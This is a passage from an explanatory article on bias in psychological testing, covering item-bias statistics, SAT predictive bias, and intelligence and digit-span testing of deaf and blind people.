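| 10 to 14 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 30 | 3 |
| 15 to 19 | 80 / 20 | 20 / 15 | 3 |

Overall, 65 percent of the hearing children and 40 percent of the deaf children get the item right. Part of this gap exists because more of the deaf children are in the lower band. To remove that part, the analyst compares the groups within each band, using the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. In the lower band the odds are 1 for hearing children and one third for deaf children, so the odds ratio is 3. The ratio is also 3 in the upper band.

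In real data, the odds ratio differs from band to band, so the method combines the bands. For each band, the analyst multiplies the number of hearing children who got the item right by the number of deaf children who got it wrong, then divides by the number of children in the band. Here the results for the two bands add up to about 19.6. The same calculation with hearing children's wrong answers and deaf children's right answers gives about 6.5. Dividing 19.6 by 6.5 gives a combined odds ratio of 3, whereas a fair item would give about 1. A significance test then shows whether chance could explain the difference from 1.

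The method has two weaknesses. First, it can miss an item that favours one group among weak test-takers and the other group among strong ones, because the two effects cancel. Second, it relies on total scores, which can be unfair if the items are. If every item is spoken and equally affected, the deaf children's totals will be too low, the analyst will match these children with less able hearing children, and no item will stand out. This is the same problem as with the four intercepts. Analysts often remove the items they have flagged and regroup everyone by their new totals, but this helps only when most items are sound.

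Meredith traced item bias to group differences in abilities the test is not meant to measure, such as lip-reading in the marble problem. A flagged item is therefore a reason to ask what else the item requires. If the test is meant to measure that too, the item may be worth keeping.

### Does equal prediction show equal measurement?

Employers and universities have usually asked a more practical question, which is whether a given score forecasts the same outcome for everyone. To find out, a researcher fits the equation

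Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG + error

where Y is the outcome, such as college grades, X is the test score, and G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, one line serves both groups and the test shows no predictive bias. If b₂ is negative, members of the group coded 1 get lower grades than others with the same score, and a common line will overpredict their results. If b₃ differs from zero, an extra point on the test is worth more in one group than in the other.

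The best-known results concern the SAT, the American college admissions test. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) used data on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. Black students' first-year grades were on average 0.19 of a grade point below those of white students with the same SAT scores and high school grades. Many earlier studies had also found such overprediction, but it does not by itself show that the SAT favors Black students.

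But when Culpepper and colleagues fitted a factor model to the same data, they found that Black students scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on the mathematics section than white students at the same level of the common factor. The difference was significant at the 1 percent level in about three quarters of their comparisons. The writing section showed no such difference. So the SAT appeared both to overpredict Black students' grades and to understate their standing in mathematics.

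The second finding depends on two assumptions. Culpepper and colleagues had to assume that one section was fair in order to judge the others, and they chose critical reading. They also assumed that all three sections measure a single ability, so a real difference in specifically mathematical skill, perhaps from worse teaching, would look like a biased intercept. Their result shows that the mathematics section is inconsistent with the other two, but doesn't identify the cause.

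Roger Millsap, a co-author of that study, had shown in 1995 that equal measurement and equal prediction tend to exclude each other. According to Sočan's summary of this duality theorem, either can hold, but both hold together only under restrictive conditions.

The four-subtest example shows why. Suppose that the test is fair, with an ω of 0.88, that ability affects school marks in the same way in both groups, and that one group's average ability is one standard deviation lower. By Sočan's formula, members of that group have on average 0.12 of a standard deviation less ability than members of the other group with the same score. Their marks will therefore be a little lower than their scores predict, and the regression will indicate bias although the test has none. One prediction line would fit both groups only if the test were unfair, with scores about 2 IQ points too low for every member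 of the lower group.

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same average ability and the test is equally reliable in both, or if the test contains no error. The theorem also allows both equal measurement and equal prediction to fail, as they seem to for the SAT. Allowing for measurement error shrank the SAT's average gap in predicted grades only from 0.19 to 0.17, so unreliability explains little of the gap. Showing that a test predicts equally well for two groups therefore does not show that it measures equally well in both. In *Larry P.*, the state's lawyers had not shown equal prediction either.

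### How much is a passed test worth?

One practical weakness of invariance tests is that the result depends on a threshold somebody chose. The older approach uses a chi-square test to check whether forcing the groups to be equal makes the fit significantly worse, but Gunn (2019) notes that larger samples produce more significant results. With enough people, even a trivial difference will count as a failure. Many researchers instead use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model fits than one in which the subtests are unrelated. Following a simulation study from 2002, they treat a drop of more than 0.01 as a failure.

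In *Testing for Construct Bias in the Differential Ability Scales, Second Edition*, Trundt, Keith and colleagues (2017) compared 407 African American children with four random subsamples of white children on the same intelligence test. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by 0.0104, 0.0097, 0.0094 and 0.0104. Under the rule that a drop of more than 0.01 indicates bias, the test was biased in the first and last comparisons and fair in the other two, although the four drops were nearly the same.

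A sensible response is to report how many points people lose because of the difference and let readers judge whether that matters. Gunn proposed four new measures for doing this. Trundt and colleagues instead let one intercept differ between the groups in each comparison, after which all four comparisons passed easily. They concluded that the remaining differences were minor and did not affect the composite scores that psychologists use.

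Partial invariance means letting a few parts of a test differ between groups while keeping the rest equal. De Beuckelaer and Swinnen report that methodologists disagree about whether this is enough for comparing groups. It lets researchers keep a test with one bad subtest, but they have to assume that the remaining subtests are fair, usually because most of the subtests agree with one another. In the four-subtest example there was no majority, and if there had been three spoken subtests and one silent one, the fair silent subtest would have looked biased. Even when the statistician's model allows for the bad subtest, an examiner who simply adds up the scores will still count it unless the publisher drops it from the total.

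Small samples are a more serious problem for the groups discussed so far. The test passed every comparison for the Asian children in Trundt and colleagues' study, but there were only 98 of them, so this is weaker evidence of fairness than the same result from 400 would be. Studies of people with rare conditions may have only fifteen participants. In a sample that small, even the average score on a subtest with a standard deviation of 3 has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, and estimates of loadings are far less certain. A researcher who finds no significant bias in such a group has therefore learned very little about whether the test is fair.

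Pooling data from several clinics can help if the people are alike enough to form one group, which is doubtful for deaf children. With fifteen people, it may be better to give each one the same kind of problem in two input channels. Each person's results in one channel can then be compared with their own results in the other, so differences in ability between people no longer affect the comparison.

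Researchers can also start from the wrong model. Trundt and colleagues cite evidence that the current Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, the WISC-V, measures the same abilities in Black, Hispanic and white American children. But Dombrowski, McGill, Canivez and colleagues (2025) dispute the test's factor structure. The publisher groups the main subtests under five abilities, and critics have argued that two of them, visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning, are not separate. A study that starts from a contested structure may find that it fits both groups, even with equal loadings and intercepts, without showing that the abilities it names exist in either group. This objection applies less to findings about the total score than to findings about the separate abilities.

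### Is non-invariance an overstated problem?

Some researchers think the field takes these tests far too seriously. The sharpest dispute is about surveys that compare values across many countries, where invariance often fails. *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) contains a reply from Welzel, a political scientist, who complained that researchers were discarding useful indices because the items did not correlate with each other in the same way in every country. He thinks it matters more that an index relates to other variables as theory predicts.

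In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argued that the limits of a survey scale can make loadings differ between countries even if everyone understands the questions identically. In a country where the average answer is near the top of the scale, people have little room to differ, so their answers to different questions correlate weakly, which changes the loadings. They also argued that such differences are not conclusive evidence about what people understood, and that their own index of "emancipative values" worked well despite them.

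Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) made three replies in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. First, they thought Welzel's side lacked a sufficient theoretical basis for treating an index of values as something its items add up to, like the cost of a basket of goods, so that the items need not share a common cause. Second, factor models for answers in a few ordered categories can deal with the ends of a scale. Third, comparing how an index relates to other variables in different countries already assumes that the index is comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) raised similar objections in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) kept their position in *Against the Mainstream* and offered a mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

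The arithmetic argument is somewhat persuasive for ability tests. If a subtest has too few easy items, the scores of a low-scoring group bunch together in just this way, and the subtest's loadings will differ between groups even if the items require the same ability of everyone. Researchers therefore need to explain why a test of invariance failed before they conclude that the construct has changed. Whatever the cause, the bunched scores are still a poor basis for comparing group averages.

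Welzel's proposal to rely on a test's correlations with outside measures is much weaker. If a spoken test lowers every deaf child's score by 12 IQ points, the correlation between IQ and school marks among deaf children stays the same, because subtracting a constant from every score does not change a correlation. His check would miss this bias, and so would the invariance tests that his critics defend.

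## What do standard intelligence tests measure in deaf and blind people?

Deaf people have taken intelligence tests for more than a century, usually ones normed on hearing people. Researchers have checked some of these tests for bias against deaf children, mostly with small samples. The verbal tests do badly in these checks, as expected. The nonverbal tests do better, but their results are harder to interpret because many deaf children had no fully usable language in their first years, which may have affected how they reason.

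### Verbal scores

In the 1990s the psychologist Susan Maller compared deaf and hearing children on the verbal questions of the WISC-III, the 1991 edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. She found differential item functioning in some of them, meaning that deaf and hearing children of equal ability had different chances of answering correctly. One likely reason is that hearing children pick up many words and facts by overhearing other people. Signing a question can also make it easier or harder. An article in The Psychologist gives a clearer example from a scale of everyday functioning, where the item "Makes telephone calls" underestimates what a deaf person can do.

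A few unsuitable items can lower a child's score by more points than those items are worth. Items in Wechsler subtests run from easiest to hardest for the norm sample, and the examiner stops after several failures in a row. Suppose the examiner stops a vocabulary test after three failures. A deaf girl knows the first ten words, misses the next three because people say them more often than they write or sign them, and would have known the five after that. She gets 10 points, while a hearing child who knows the same number of words, but the first fifteen, gets 15.

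Krouse (2008), in *The Reliability and Validity of the WISC-IV with Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children*, collected the scores of 128 children from psychologists who worked with them. The children averaged 80.9 on Verbal Comprehension, lower than about nine in ten children in the norm sample. They averaged 93.2 on Perceptual Reasoning, which consists of visual puzzles. Psychologists mostly test children when someone has a question about them, so these averages may underestimate the scores of deaf children in general.

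Eight of the ten subtests and composites that Krouse checked were more reliable than in the norm sample. This is limited support for the test, because unequal chances to learn English would also make scores consistent by affecting every verbal item. Krouse called the evidence for validity inconclusive. Only 29 of the 44 correlations between subtests were clearly above zero, although Wechsler subtests nearly always correlate positively in the general population.

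The subtests may also not group in the usual way. *Factor-Analysis of the WISC-III with Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* (Sullivan and Montoya, 1997) reports two factors in the scores of 106 children, language comprehension and visual-spatial organisation, whereas the publisher's model has four. The test therefore appears to fail even configural invariance, but small samples often yield fewer factors. A proper check would fit the same model to deaf and hearing children together.

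Newer results suggest a smaller gap. In *An investigation of the cognitive profile of deaf and hard of hearing students*, 49 pupils in the first five school grades scored in the average range on most of the WISC-V and slightly below it on verbal knowledge. Hospitals now screen newborns for deafness, so doctors diagnose it much earlier. Earlier diagnosis may have helped these children, but the sample is too small to show it.

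### What "nonverbal" means

Krouse's average of 93 on the visual puzzles is surprising, because most of the better earlier studies had found that deaf children averaged close to 100 on nonverbal tests. Day, Adams Costa and Raiford (2015) pass on one possible explanation in *Testing Children Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, a report for the test's publisher. The previous edition's performance scale depended more on spatial and motor skill, while Perceptual Reasoning depended more on reasoning. Deaf people have tended to score lower on nonverbal tests that involve little handling of objects than on performance tests. So deaf children can score differently on two tests that are both called nonverbal.

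"Nonverbal" can describe how the examiner explains the task, how the test-taker answers, what the items consist of, or how the test-taker thinks. In the Universal Nonverbal Intelligence Test (UNIT), the examiner uses only gestures and the child answers by pointing or moving objects. The Nonverbal Index of the current Wechsler tests requires no spoken answers, but the test-taker still has to understand instructions given in words.

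A child may still talk herself through a puzzle explained in pantomime. Reesman and colleagues note that a mental rotation task explained in speech probably depends more on spatial skill. For a child with little language, the pantomimed puzzle could therefore be the more verbal test. Either test is suitable if the psychologist only wants to keep hearing loss from affecting the score, provided the instructions are clear to the child. A psychologist who wants to measure reasoning independently of language needs evidence about how children solve the items.

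### Checks on nonverbal tests

Researchers have examined the UNIT most closely. Reesman and colleagues report that Maller (2000) looked for differential item functioning in four of its subtests and found none. Maller and Brian French later compared the whole test's factor structure in a deaf sample and the standardisation sample. They found partial invariance, with the intercept for the Analogic Reasoning subtest differing between the two groups.

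These two findings can both be right. If all the analogies are harder for deaf children by about the same amount, comparing the analogies with one another will not reveal it, but comparing the whole subtest with other subtests may. Analogic Reasoning includes analogies between pictures of familiar objects, such as a hand and a glove. Knowing how people talk about these objects could help a child solve the analogies, though the shifted intercept alone does not show that this is the cause. Anyone comparing deaf and hearing children's UNIT totals should at least check whether the result changes without this subtest.

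Reesman and colleagues searched the manuals and research literature on 13 intelligence tests and found some assessment of bias with deaf or hard-of-hearing children for seven of them, five of which are nonverbal. They found none for the other six, which included the Stanford-Binet and the WISC-IV. They counted a test as assessed if any such information existed.

The manuals for 11 of the 13 tests gave some guidance on administration, but only seven gave guidance on interpreting the scores. Some publishers had tested 30 to 50 deaf children and reported the averages without adequately describing the children's hearing loss or how they communicated. A psychologist therefore can't tell whether the child she is testing resembles the sample.

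### The publisher's advice on the WAIS-5

Pearson published the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5) in 2024 and a report on deaf test-takers in October 2025. In that report, *Testing Individuals Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, Day, Adams Costa and Turner (2025) acknowledge that the norm sample excluded people with significant or uncorrected hearing loss and that evidence on reliability and validity for deaf people is "not yet available". The 2015 report acknowledged the same limits for the WISC-V, a year after that test came out.

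Day and colleagues nevertheless rate each subtest's appropriateness from 1 to 5 for different ways of communicating. For people who use American Sign Language (ASL), Matrix Reasoning and Block Design get a 5, Digits Forward a 3, Vocabulary a 2, and Information and Arithmetic a 1. These ratings assume the person is fluent. They are based on the judgement of two consultants and earlier work by the psychologist Steven Hardy-Braz, and Day and colleagues cite no WAIS-5 results from deaf people to support them. Oddly, for people who use speech, the expanded verbal index gets a 5, although the four verbal subtests each get a 4.

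Pearson sells the test and employs one of the three authors, so the passages that discourage its use are more credible than the ratings. Day and colleagues warn that the Full Scale IQ and the Verbal Comprehension score are not valid for certain deaf people when examiners use them for their original purpose. They suggest the Nonverbal Index instead, calling it "likely" to be a better estimate where the verbal subtests are unsuitable. They cite earlier studies in which deaf people did about as well as hearing people on nonverbal reasoning tests. When they discuss validity, they do not mention the average of 93 from the WISC-IV, which the 2015 report had discussed. That figure came from children taking a different test, but the evidence for the index so far also comes from other tests.

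A single set of rules for "deaf adults" can't cover both people who lost their hearing late in life and people who were born deaf. A woman who lost her hearing at seventy learned her vocabulary in the same way as the norm sample. The questions suit her, but she may mishear the examiner, and amplification or print may solve much of that problem. A man who has been deaf from birth may understand a signed question perfectly and still have had fewer chances to learn the answer. His difficulty comes from the background knowledge the items require rather than from the input channel.

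### Test bias or a real effect of language deprivation?

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign. *Recent Issues in the Use of Signed Language Assessments* cites an estimate that only about 5 percent of deaf and hard-of-hearing children in the United States grow up immersed in ASL with deaf, signing parents. Many of the others spend their early years without full access to any language, because they cannot hear speech clearly and meet few fluent signers.

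*Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* (Marshall, Jones and colleagues, 2015) compared three groups of British children aged 6 to 11. Eight were native signers who had learned British Sign Language from their deaf parents since birth. Nineteen were deaf children who started learning it later, at almost three on average and at nine in one case. The remaining 28 were hearing. Parents and teachers said that none of the children had learning difficulties.

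All the children took a matrix test, in which they chose the piece that completed a pattern. They also took two working-memory tests that combined remembering with other mental work. In one, the child tapped blocks in the reverse of the examiner's order. In the other, the child picked the odd shape out of each row of three and then had to recall where the odd shapes had been.

| Group | Children | Matrix reasoning, as an IQ | Blocks in reverse, points | Odd one out, points |
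|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native signers | 8 | 118 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| Later signers | 19 | 97 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Hearing children | 28 | 109 | 6.2 | 12.1 |

The native signers scored 21 IQ points higher than the later signers on matrix reasoning. With so few children, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 32 points. The later signers scored close to the average of the norm sample, so the gap doesn't show that they had an impairment. The two other groups happened to score well above that average.

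The working-memory results are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The native signers did better than the later signers on both tests, but only the differences between the later signers and the hearing children were statistically significant. Marshall and colleagues also adjusted these scores for age and matrix reasoning. If early language affects both reasoning and memory, adjusting for reasoning removes part of the effect they were looking for. Across all the children, however, vocabulary predicted working memory. On the odd-one-out test, age and matrix reasoning explained 23 percent of the variance, and adding two language measures raised this to 47 percent.

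Even if the 21-point gap on the matrix test is real, it could still reflect test bias that underestimates children who learned to sign late. These children may follow the instructions less well, even in sign language, or have had less practice with puzzles. Or they may reason as well as the others but have fewer names for shapes and patterns, so they have to hold them in mind as images.

But a low score might also be accurate. Children learn a great deal about categories, causes and comparisons by talking with adults, and a child who misses several years of this may reason less well as a result. Giving her an easier nonverbal test would then raise her score but hide a problem that her school ought to know about. The low score would reflect only her present ability, so it would not mean that she could not catch up.

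A third possibility is that early language had little to do with the gap. Native signers usually have hereditary deafness, but whatever caused deafness in some of the later signers may also have caused mild brain damage that parents and teachers had not noticed. Marshall and colleagues add that deaf parents may differ from hearing parents in how they form attachments with a deaf child and get the child's attention.

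Several kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could teach the later signers the puzzle format, using different patterns, before testing them again. If the gap nearly closed after an hour's practice, years of lost reasoning would be an unlikely cause.
- They could keep the children's verbal thinking busy during the test, for instance by having them repeat an irrelevant sign. If native signers then lost most of their lead, they had probably been using language to solve the puzzles. The makers of the test would still have to decide whether reasoning with the help of language belongs to the construct.
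- To separate heredity from language, they could study deaf children who have deaf siblings but hearing parents. Such children often have hereditary deafness without having had fluent signing from birth. Kusche, Greenberg and Garfield, in *Nonverbal intelligence and verbal achievement in deaf adolescents*, used this design, comparing 20 of them and 19 children of deaf parents with matched controls. Groups of that size can reliably detect only large differences.
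- The most direct evidence would come from following children with the same cause of deafness who gain full access to a language at different ages. If early language affects reasoning, those who got it sooner should do better on several kinds of reasoning task, including learning something new outside a test.

A check for measurement invariance would help if the gap appeared only on puzzles with easily named shapes, but not if the later signers scored lower by the same amount on every puzzle. On present evidence, a psychologist cannot assume either explanation for an individual child. She can report the score as describing what the child did, include the child's language history, and test again after the child has had good access to language for some time.

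### Should deaf people have their own norms?

Separate norms would compare a deaf child with people whose circumstances are more like her own. In 1966, Hiskey standardised the Hiskey-Nebraska Test of Learning Ability separately on deaf and hearing samples. According to *Differential ability structure in deaf and hearing children*, no other individually given intelligence test designed for deaf people had been standardised this way. Reesman and colleagues left the Hiskey-Nebraska out of their review because nobody had updated it in the previous twenty years.

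The case for separate norms is strongest for verbal tests. If deaf children average 81 on Verbal Comprehension, as in Krouse's sample, a psychologist can learn little from a score of 81 about whether something besides deafness is holding a child back. On norms for deaf children, the same child would score 100, and a child who scored 70 would clearly need a closer look. Separate norms would be even more useful for a test in sign language, because translated items may no longer have the same order of difficulty.

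But the score of 100 could mislead her school, because her vocabulary is small for an ordinary English-speaking class. If many children in the deaf sample had suffered language deprivation, the new norms would also make its effects look normal.

Braden reviewed 285 studies with more than 171,000 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. He found that separate norms for deaf people made no difference to measured IQs, and thought they might be premature, but how examiners gave the test made a substantial difference. Most of his evidence probably concerns nonverbal tests, since the Wechsler performance scales were the most popular instruments. His book *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ* likewise reported research in which deafness had little or no effect on nonverbal scores. Separate norms have little to correct where deaf and hearing people score about the same, but these findings don't settle whether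 verbal tests need such norms.

Anyone assembling a deaf norm sample would also have to decide whether to include the many deaf pupils who have another disability. Including them would lower the norms, so a child with an undiagnosed learning disability might look average, but without them the norms wouldn't represent half the pupils psychologists are most likely to test. Similar choices arise over cochlear implants, the age when a child became deaf, and the language used at home.

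There are too few deaf children to build norms from a more uniform sample. The WISC-V norms use 200 children at each year of age. Marshall and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 1,000 children is born with significant deafness, which would mean about 3,600 children a year in the United States. If 5 percent of them have deaf, signing parents, there are about 180 native signers at each age in the whole country. It would therefore be more practical to keep the ordinary norms and publish results from well-described groups of deaf children beside them, so that a psychologist can compare a child with both.

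### Blind people and the verbal half of the test

Examiners usually give blind people only the verbal subtests and treat the result as an estimate of general intelligence. The questions and answers are spoken, so blindness interferes little with taking the test. But the score leaves out reasoning about space and patterns, which a blind person needs to find the way through an unfamiliar building or work out how a machine fits together. A blind man with a verbal IQ of 100 and a deaf man with a nonverbal IQ of 100 may have taken none of the same subtests.

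Some verbal questions also rely on visual experience. A child who has never seen colours or a distant mountain can learn the words for them, but has fewer chances to. In the 1960s, Tillman and Osborne found that blind children did better than sighted children at repeating digits and worse at explaining what two things have in common. Older editions of the adult Wechsler test counted digit repetition towards verbal IQ, so a good memory could hide a weakness in verbal reasoning.

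Psychologists have developed tests that blind people take by touch. In the Haptic Intelligence Scale, which Harriet and Phil Shurrager published in 1964, blind adults arranged blocks with rough and smooth surfaces into designs, assembled objects, and did sums on an abacus. T. Ernest Newland's Blind Learning Aptitude Test followed a few years later. Children feel raised patterns and find the one that is different or completes a set. In the Netherlands, Dekker and colleagues developed a test for children with visual impairments that combined verbal and tactile tasks.

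None of these tests has become as standard as the Wechsler scales. Norms go out of date, and there are too few blind people to update them often. Comparing blind and sighted people is also difficult, because blindfolding the sighted group removes the difference in sight but not the difference in practice. People who became blind in childhood have spent years exploring things by touch. Someone who recently lost their sight lacks this practice and may do poorly for that reason alone.

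The evidence is better that blind people have a strong memory for what they hear. Raz and colleagues (2007), in *Superior Serial Memory in the Blind*, read lists of twenty words to people blind from birth and to sighted people. The blind participants recalled more words, and their advantage was greatest when recalling long runs in the right order. Withagen and colleagues (2013), in *Short Term Memory and Working Memory in Blind Versus Sighted Children*, also found an advantage in blind ten-year-olds, including on tasks where they had to work on what they remembered. Everyday practice is a plausible reason, since blind people often have to remember what sighted people can look up again.

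These memory tests are meant to measure how well people remember spoken words, so there is no reason to call the scores biased. Sighted people who score very well on a memory subtest are more likely to score above average on other subtests. But if blind people's memory is better because they use it more, the same score is weaker evidence about their other abilities, which the examiner has to test separately.

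## Does a test survive being moved into another sense or language?

Blind people tend to do well at repeating digits, while deaf people who sign tend to do badly. Pintner and Paterson were already comparing deaf and hearing children's memory for digits in 1917. Researchers still disagree about why signers remember fewer digits, even though the task looks easy to move from speech to sign because nearly every schoolchild knows the numbers from one to nine.

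In the usual digit span test, an examiner says one digit per second and the test-taker repeats the digits in order. The lists start at two digits and get longer, with two lists of each length, and the test ends when the person fails both lists of one length. Their digit span is the length of the longest list they repeated correctly. English speakers average about seven, and users of American Sign Language (ASL) about five.

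### Five signs against seven words

One old explanation was that signs take longer to produce than words. People remember fewer digits in languages with long digit names. A University of Rochester news release gives a span of about nine for Chinese, which has short digit names, and closer to five for Welsh. Another explanation was that signed digits look alike. In many sign languages they differ only in handshape, and people easily mix up similar items, such as rhyming words. A third possibility was that deaf people had poorer memories.

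Boutla, Supalla and colleagues (2004) tested these explanations in *Short-term memory span*. They gave English speakers spoken digits and signers fingerspelled letters. Signers are well practised at fingerspelling, the chosen letters look distinct, and a signer can produce them as fast as a speaker can say digits. The signers still remembered only about five, so neither slow signs nor similar signs could explain the gap.

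Hearing people who were fluent in both languages, many of whom had grown up with deaf relatives, also took the test. They remembered about seven items when they heard them and about five when they saw them signed. This is the most convincing result, because a poor memory can't explain why the same person does worse in one language than in the other, and deafness can't explain it in people who can hear.

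In another experiment, participants saw or heard a list of words, such as "boat" and "table", and had to use each word in a sentence, in any order. Signers and speakers did equally well on this task, which requires working memory. A signer with a span of five therefore seems to have as much memory available for using language as a speaker with a span of seven. But people may remember words by their meaning when they build sentences, which is harder to do with digits, so the two tasks may use different kinds of memory.

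### Were the lists comparable?

Margaret Wilson and Karen Emmorey objected that digits are unusually easy to remember in English, so comparing them with signed letters favoured the speakers. They tested both groups on the same letters, chosen to take equally long to say and to sign. English speakers then remembered 5.3 letters on average, about as many as signers. In Medical Xpress' *Sign language study reveals key finding about short-term memory* (2006), Wilson concluded that short-term memory is equal in the two languages and is limited in both by the time needed to articulate the items.

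The authors of the first study and a new colleague replied that many of these letters sound alike in English. B rhymes with V, for instance, and F, S, X and L all start with the same vowel. Bavelier, Newport and colleagues (2006), in *Persistent difference in short-term memory span between sign and speech*, tested 20 English speakers on three kinds of list and compared them with signers from the earlier study:

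| Items | Average span |
|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 7.0 |
| Spoken letters that sound different | 6.8 |
| Spoken letters used by Wilson and Emmorey | 5.6 |
| Finger-spelled letters that look different (signers) | 4.4 |

Both sides agree that signers remember four or five items, but they disagree about which English list makes a fair comparison. More data on spans may not settle this, because nobody has a common scale for how similar two handshapes are and how similar two sounds are. The dispute matters less for clinical testing, because the Wechsler tests use digits, and hearing people average about seven on them, whatever the reason.

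The gap found with ASL also appears between Italian and Italian Sign Language. In *How grammar can cope with limited short-term memory*, Geraci, Gozzi and colleagues (2008) report that it remained after they controlled for the variables they thought might be responsible. The hearing participants had no advantage on a visuospatial memory task.

### Is the difficulty in remembering the order?

Digit span requires people to remember which digits they heard and in what order. Bavelier, Newport and colleagues (2008), in *Ordered short-term memory differs in signers and speakers*, proposed that signers differ from speakers mainly in how they remember order. Native signers differed from speakers only on tasks that required them to keep the order. When bilinguals could recall a list in any order, they kept to the original order more often in English than in ASL.

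Other evidence is mixed on whether difficulty recalling items in order explains signers' disadvantage in short-term memory. In *Modality of Language Shapes Working Memory* (Wilson, Bettger and colleagues, 1997), deaf signing children recalled digits as well backward as forward, whereas hearing children did worse backward. This fits the idea that signers depend less on the original sequence. But Gozzi and colleagues later found no support for order as the cause of the disadvantage. Marshall, Mann and Morgan likewise argued in *Short-term memory in signed languages* that it isn't limited to recalling items in order.

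Hall and Bavelier tried to find the stage at which signing lowers memory span in *Short-term memory stages in sign vs. speech* (2011). They tested 61 hearing people who knew both a signed and a spoken language. Participants watched a video of someone signing or speaking digits, copied the digits as they watched by signing or silently mouthing them, and then recalled the list in sign or speech. Everyone did all eight combinations.

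The average span was 5.9 digits with ASL at every stage and 6.5 with English at every stage. When people saw signs, mouthed the English words and then answered in sign, it was 6.2, even though they had to translate twice. Answering in sign raised spans by about 0.16 of a digit on average, although it was slower. The disadvantage of ASL therefore arises while people take in and store the list, so an examiner can't remove it by letting a signer answer through another channel.

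Poor ASL skills are an unlikely explanation, because people who learned ASL from birth showed the same pattern as those who learned it later. A second experiment, with 22 people and letters that look and sound distinct, gave broadly similar results.

The gap of 0.6 digits is much smaller than the two-item gap in the original study. Copying each list may have disturbed people's memory for it, and some may have silently translated signs into English even when copying in sign. Hall and Bavelier's experiment gives good reason to think speech helps people remember lists, but it doesn't account for the whole gap.

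### Printed digits

An examiner could avoid both speech and sign by showing the digits in print. Andin, Orfanidou and colleagues did this in Sweden and Britain in *Similar digit-based working memory in deaf signers and hearing non-signers* (2013). Digits or letters appeared on a screen, one per second. The Swedish participants answered on a number pad, and the British wrote their answers down. The researchers expected everyone to convert the characters silently into their own language. They therefore predicted that similar-looking number signs would hurt the signers' memory for digits but not for letters.

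In Sweden, 18 hearing people had longer digit spans than 18 signers, but the two groups' letter spans did not differ significantly. In Britain, 30 hearing people and 24 signers did not differ significantly on either. Andin and colleagues concluded that similar-looking number signs probably cause the gap. Their data do not support this very well, because the difference between signers and hearing people should then be larger for digits than for letters, and it was not significantly larger in Sweden, in Britain or in both groups combined. They acknowledged this and advised caution.

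Print also removes an advantage of hearing people, who can briefly retain the sound of a spoken list. This may be why the gaps were smaller than in earlier studies. But Marshall and colleagues cite a study in which deaf people had shorter spans than hearing people even with written digits.

The participants also took a working-memory test. They saw sums such as 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, judged whether each was correct, and then recalled all the stated answers in order. The Swedish signers recalled 66 percent of the answers in the right position and the hearing Swedes 75 percent, while the British groups recalled 83 and 82 percent. Neither difference was significant. The British result suggests equal ability, though many participants came close to the maximum, which could have hidden a difference. With only 18 people in each group, the Swedish result is compatible both with no difference and with an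 advantage of one standard deviation for the hearing group.

### What a span of five says about a signer

Suppose a psychologist signs the digits to a deaf woman who uses ASL, and she has a span of five. That is an ordinary span for a signer, so it is no reason to suspect a problem with memory or attention, though a span of three would be. A psychologist using hearing norms might suspect a problem anyway, because they place her about one and a half standard deviations below average, and only about 6 in 100 hearing people would have a lower score. These figures use a standard deviation of about 1.3 digits among English speakers, which the results in Bavelier and colleagues' 2006 paper imply.

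Boutla and colleagues called for adjusted norms for deaf people. This seems right for signed digits, even if separate norms are harder to justify for other tests. New norms would correct the average, but they wouldn't show whether the span measures the same thing in sign. If signers rely less on order, a one-digit difference between two signers may be a better or worse indicator of their working memory than it is between two speakers. Researchers would have to check whether signed spans relate to other measures of memory, and to learning, as spoken spans do.

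Adding two digits to every deaf person's span would be a mistake, because many deaf people don't sign. In a study described by Marshall and colleagues, children with cochlear implants heard the digits spoken. About half scored more than one standard deviation below average at repeating them forward, and children with smaller vocabularies tended to do worse. A child may score low because they hear the digits unclearly, have little practice with language or have a poor memory, and an allowance for sign language wouldn't help the psychologist tell which.

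Andin and colleagues suggest using working-memory tests instead, because these may give a better picture of a deaf person's abilities. This makes sense if the psychologist wants to know how well someone can think while remembering, but it does not give her a fair measure of digit span.

### Translating verbal questions

Every digit has an equivalent sign, but some words in a vocabulary test do not. Researchers at Gallaudet, a university for deaf students in Washington, have worked on an ASL version of the WISC-V Verbal Comprehension Index. In its two main subtests, a child explains what words mean and says what two things have in common.

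The researchers first wanted to find out what the index measures in deaf children. Covid-19 prevented them from testing children in person, so they decided to produce a standard translation instead. They planned to ask members of the signing community for feedback and then film the whole administration in ASL. Other psychologists could show the film to a fluent signer or copy the signing themselves.

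Filming the signed questions lets every child see the same translation. Without a film, each examiner or interpreter translates on the spot, so two children may get questions of different difficulty. But a filmed question may still be easier or harder for deaf children than the spoken one was for the norm sample. The researchers would need results from deaf children to know how the difficulty had changed, and the pandemic interrupted that part of the project.

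Some questions become easier in sign language because signs can resemble what they mean. A hypothetical vocabulary test might ask, "What is an umbrella?" A child has to have learned the English word to answer, but the ASL sign looks like someone opening an umbrella, so a child who had never seen it might guess the answer from the examiner's hands. This would raise her score without reflecting her vocabulary, which makes it construct-irrelevant variance in her favour.

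Questions about what two things have in common can also hint at the answer when they are signed. ASL signers make the signs for female relatives near the chin and those for male relatives near the forehead, so an examiner who signs the question of how an aunt and a sister are alike gives away part of the answer. Scoring also gets harder, because a child who answers the umbrella question by pretending to open an umbrella may be describing what it does or merely repeating the sign.

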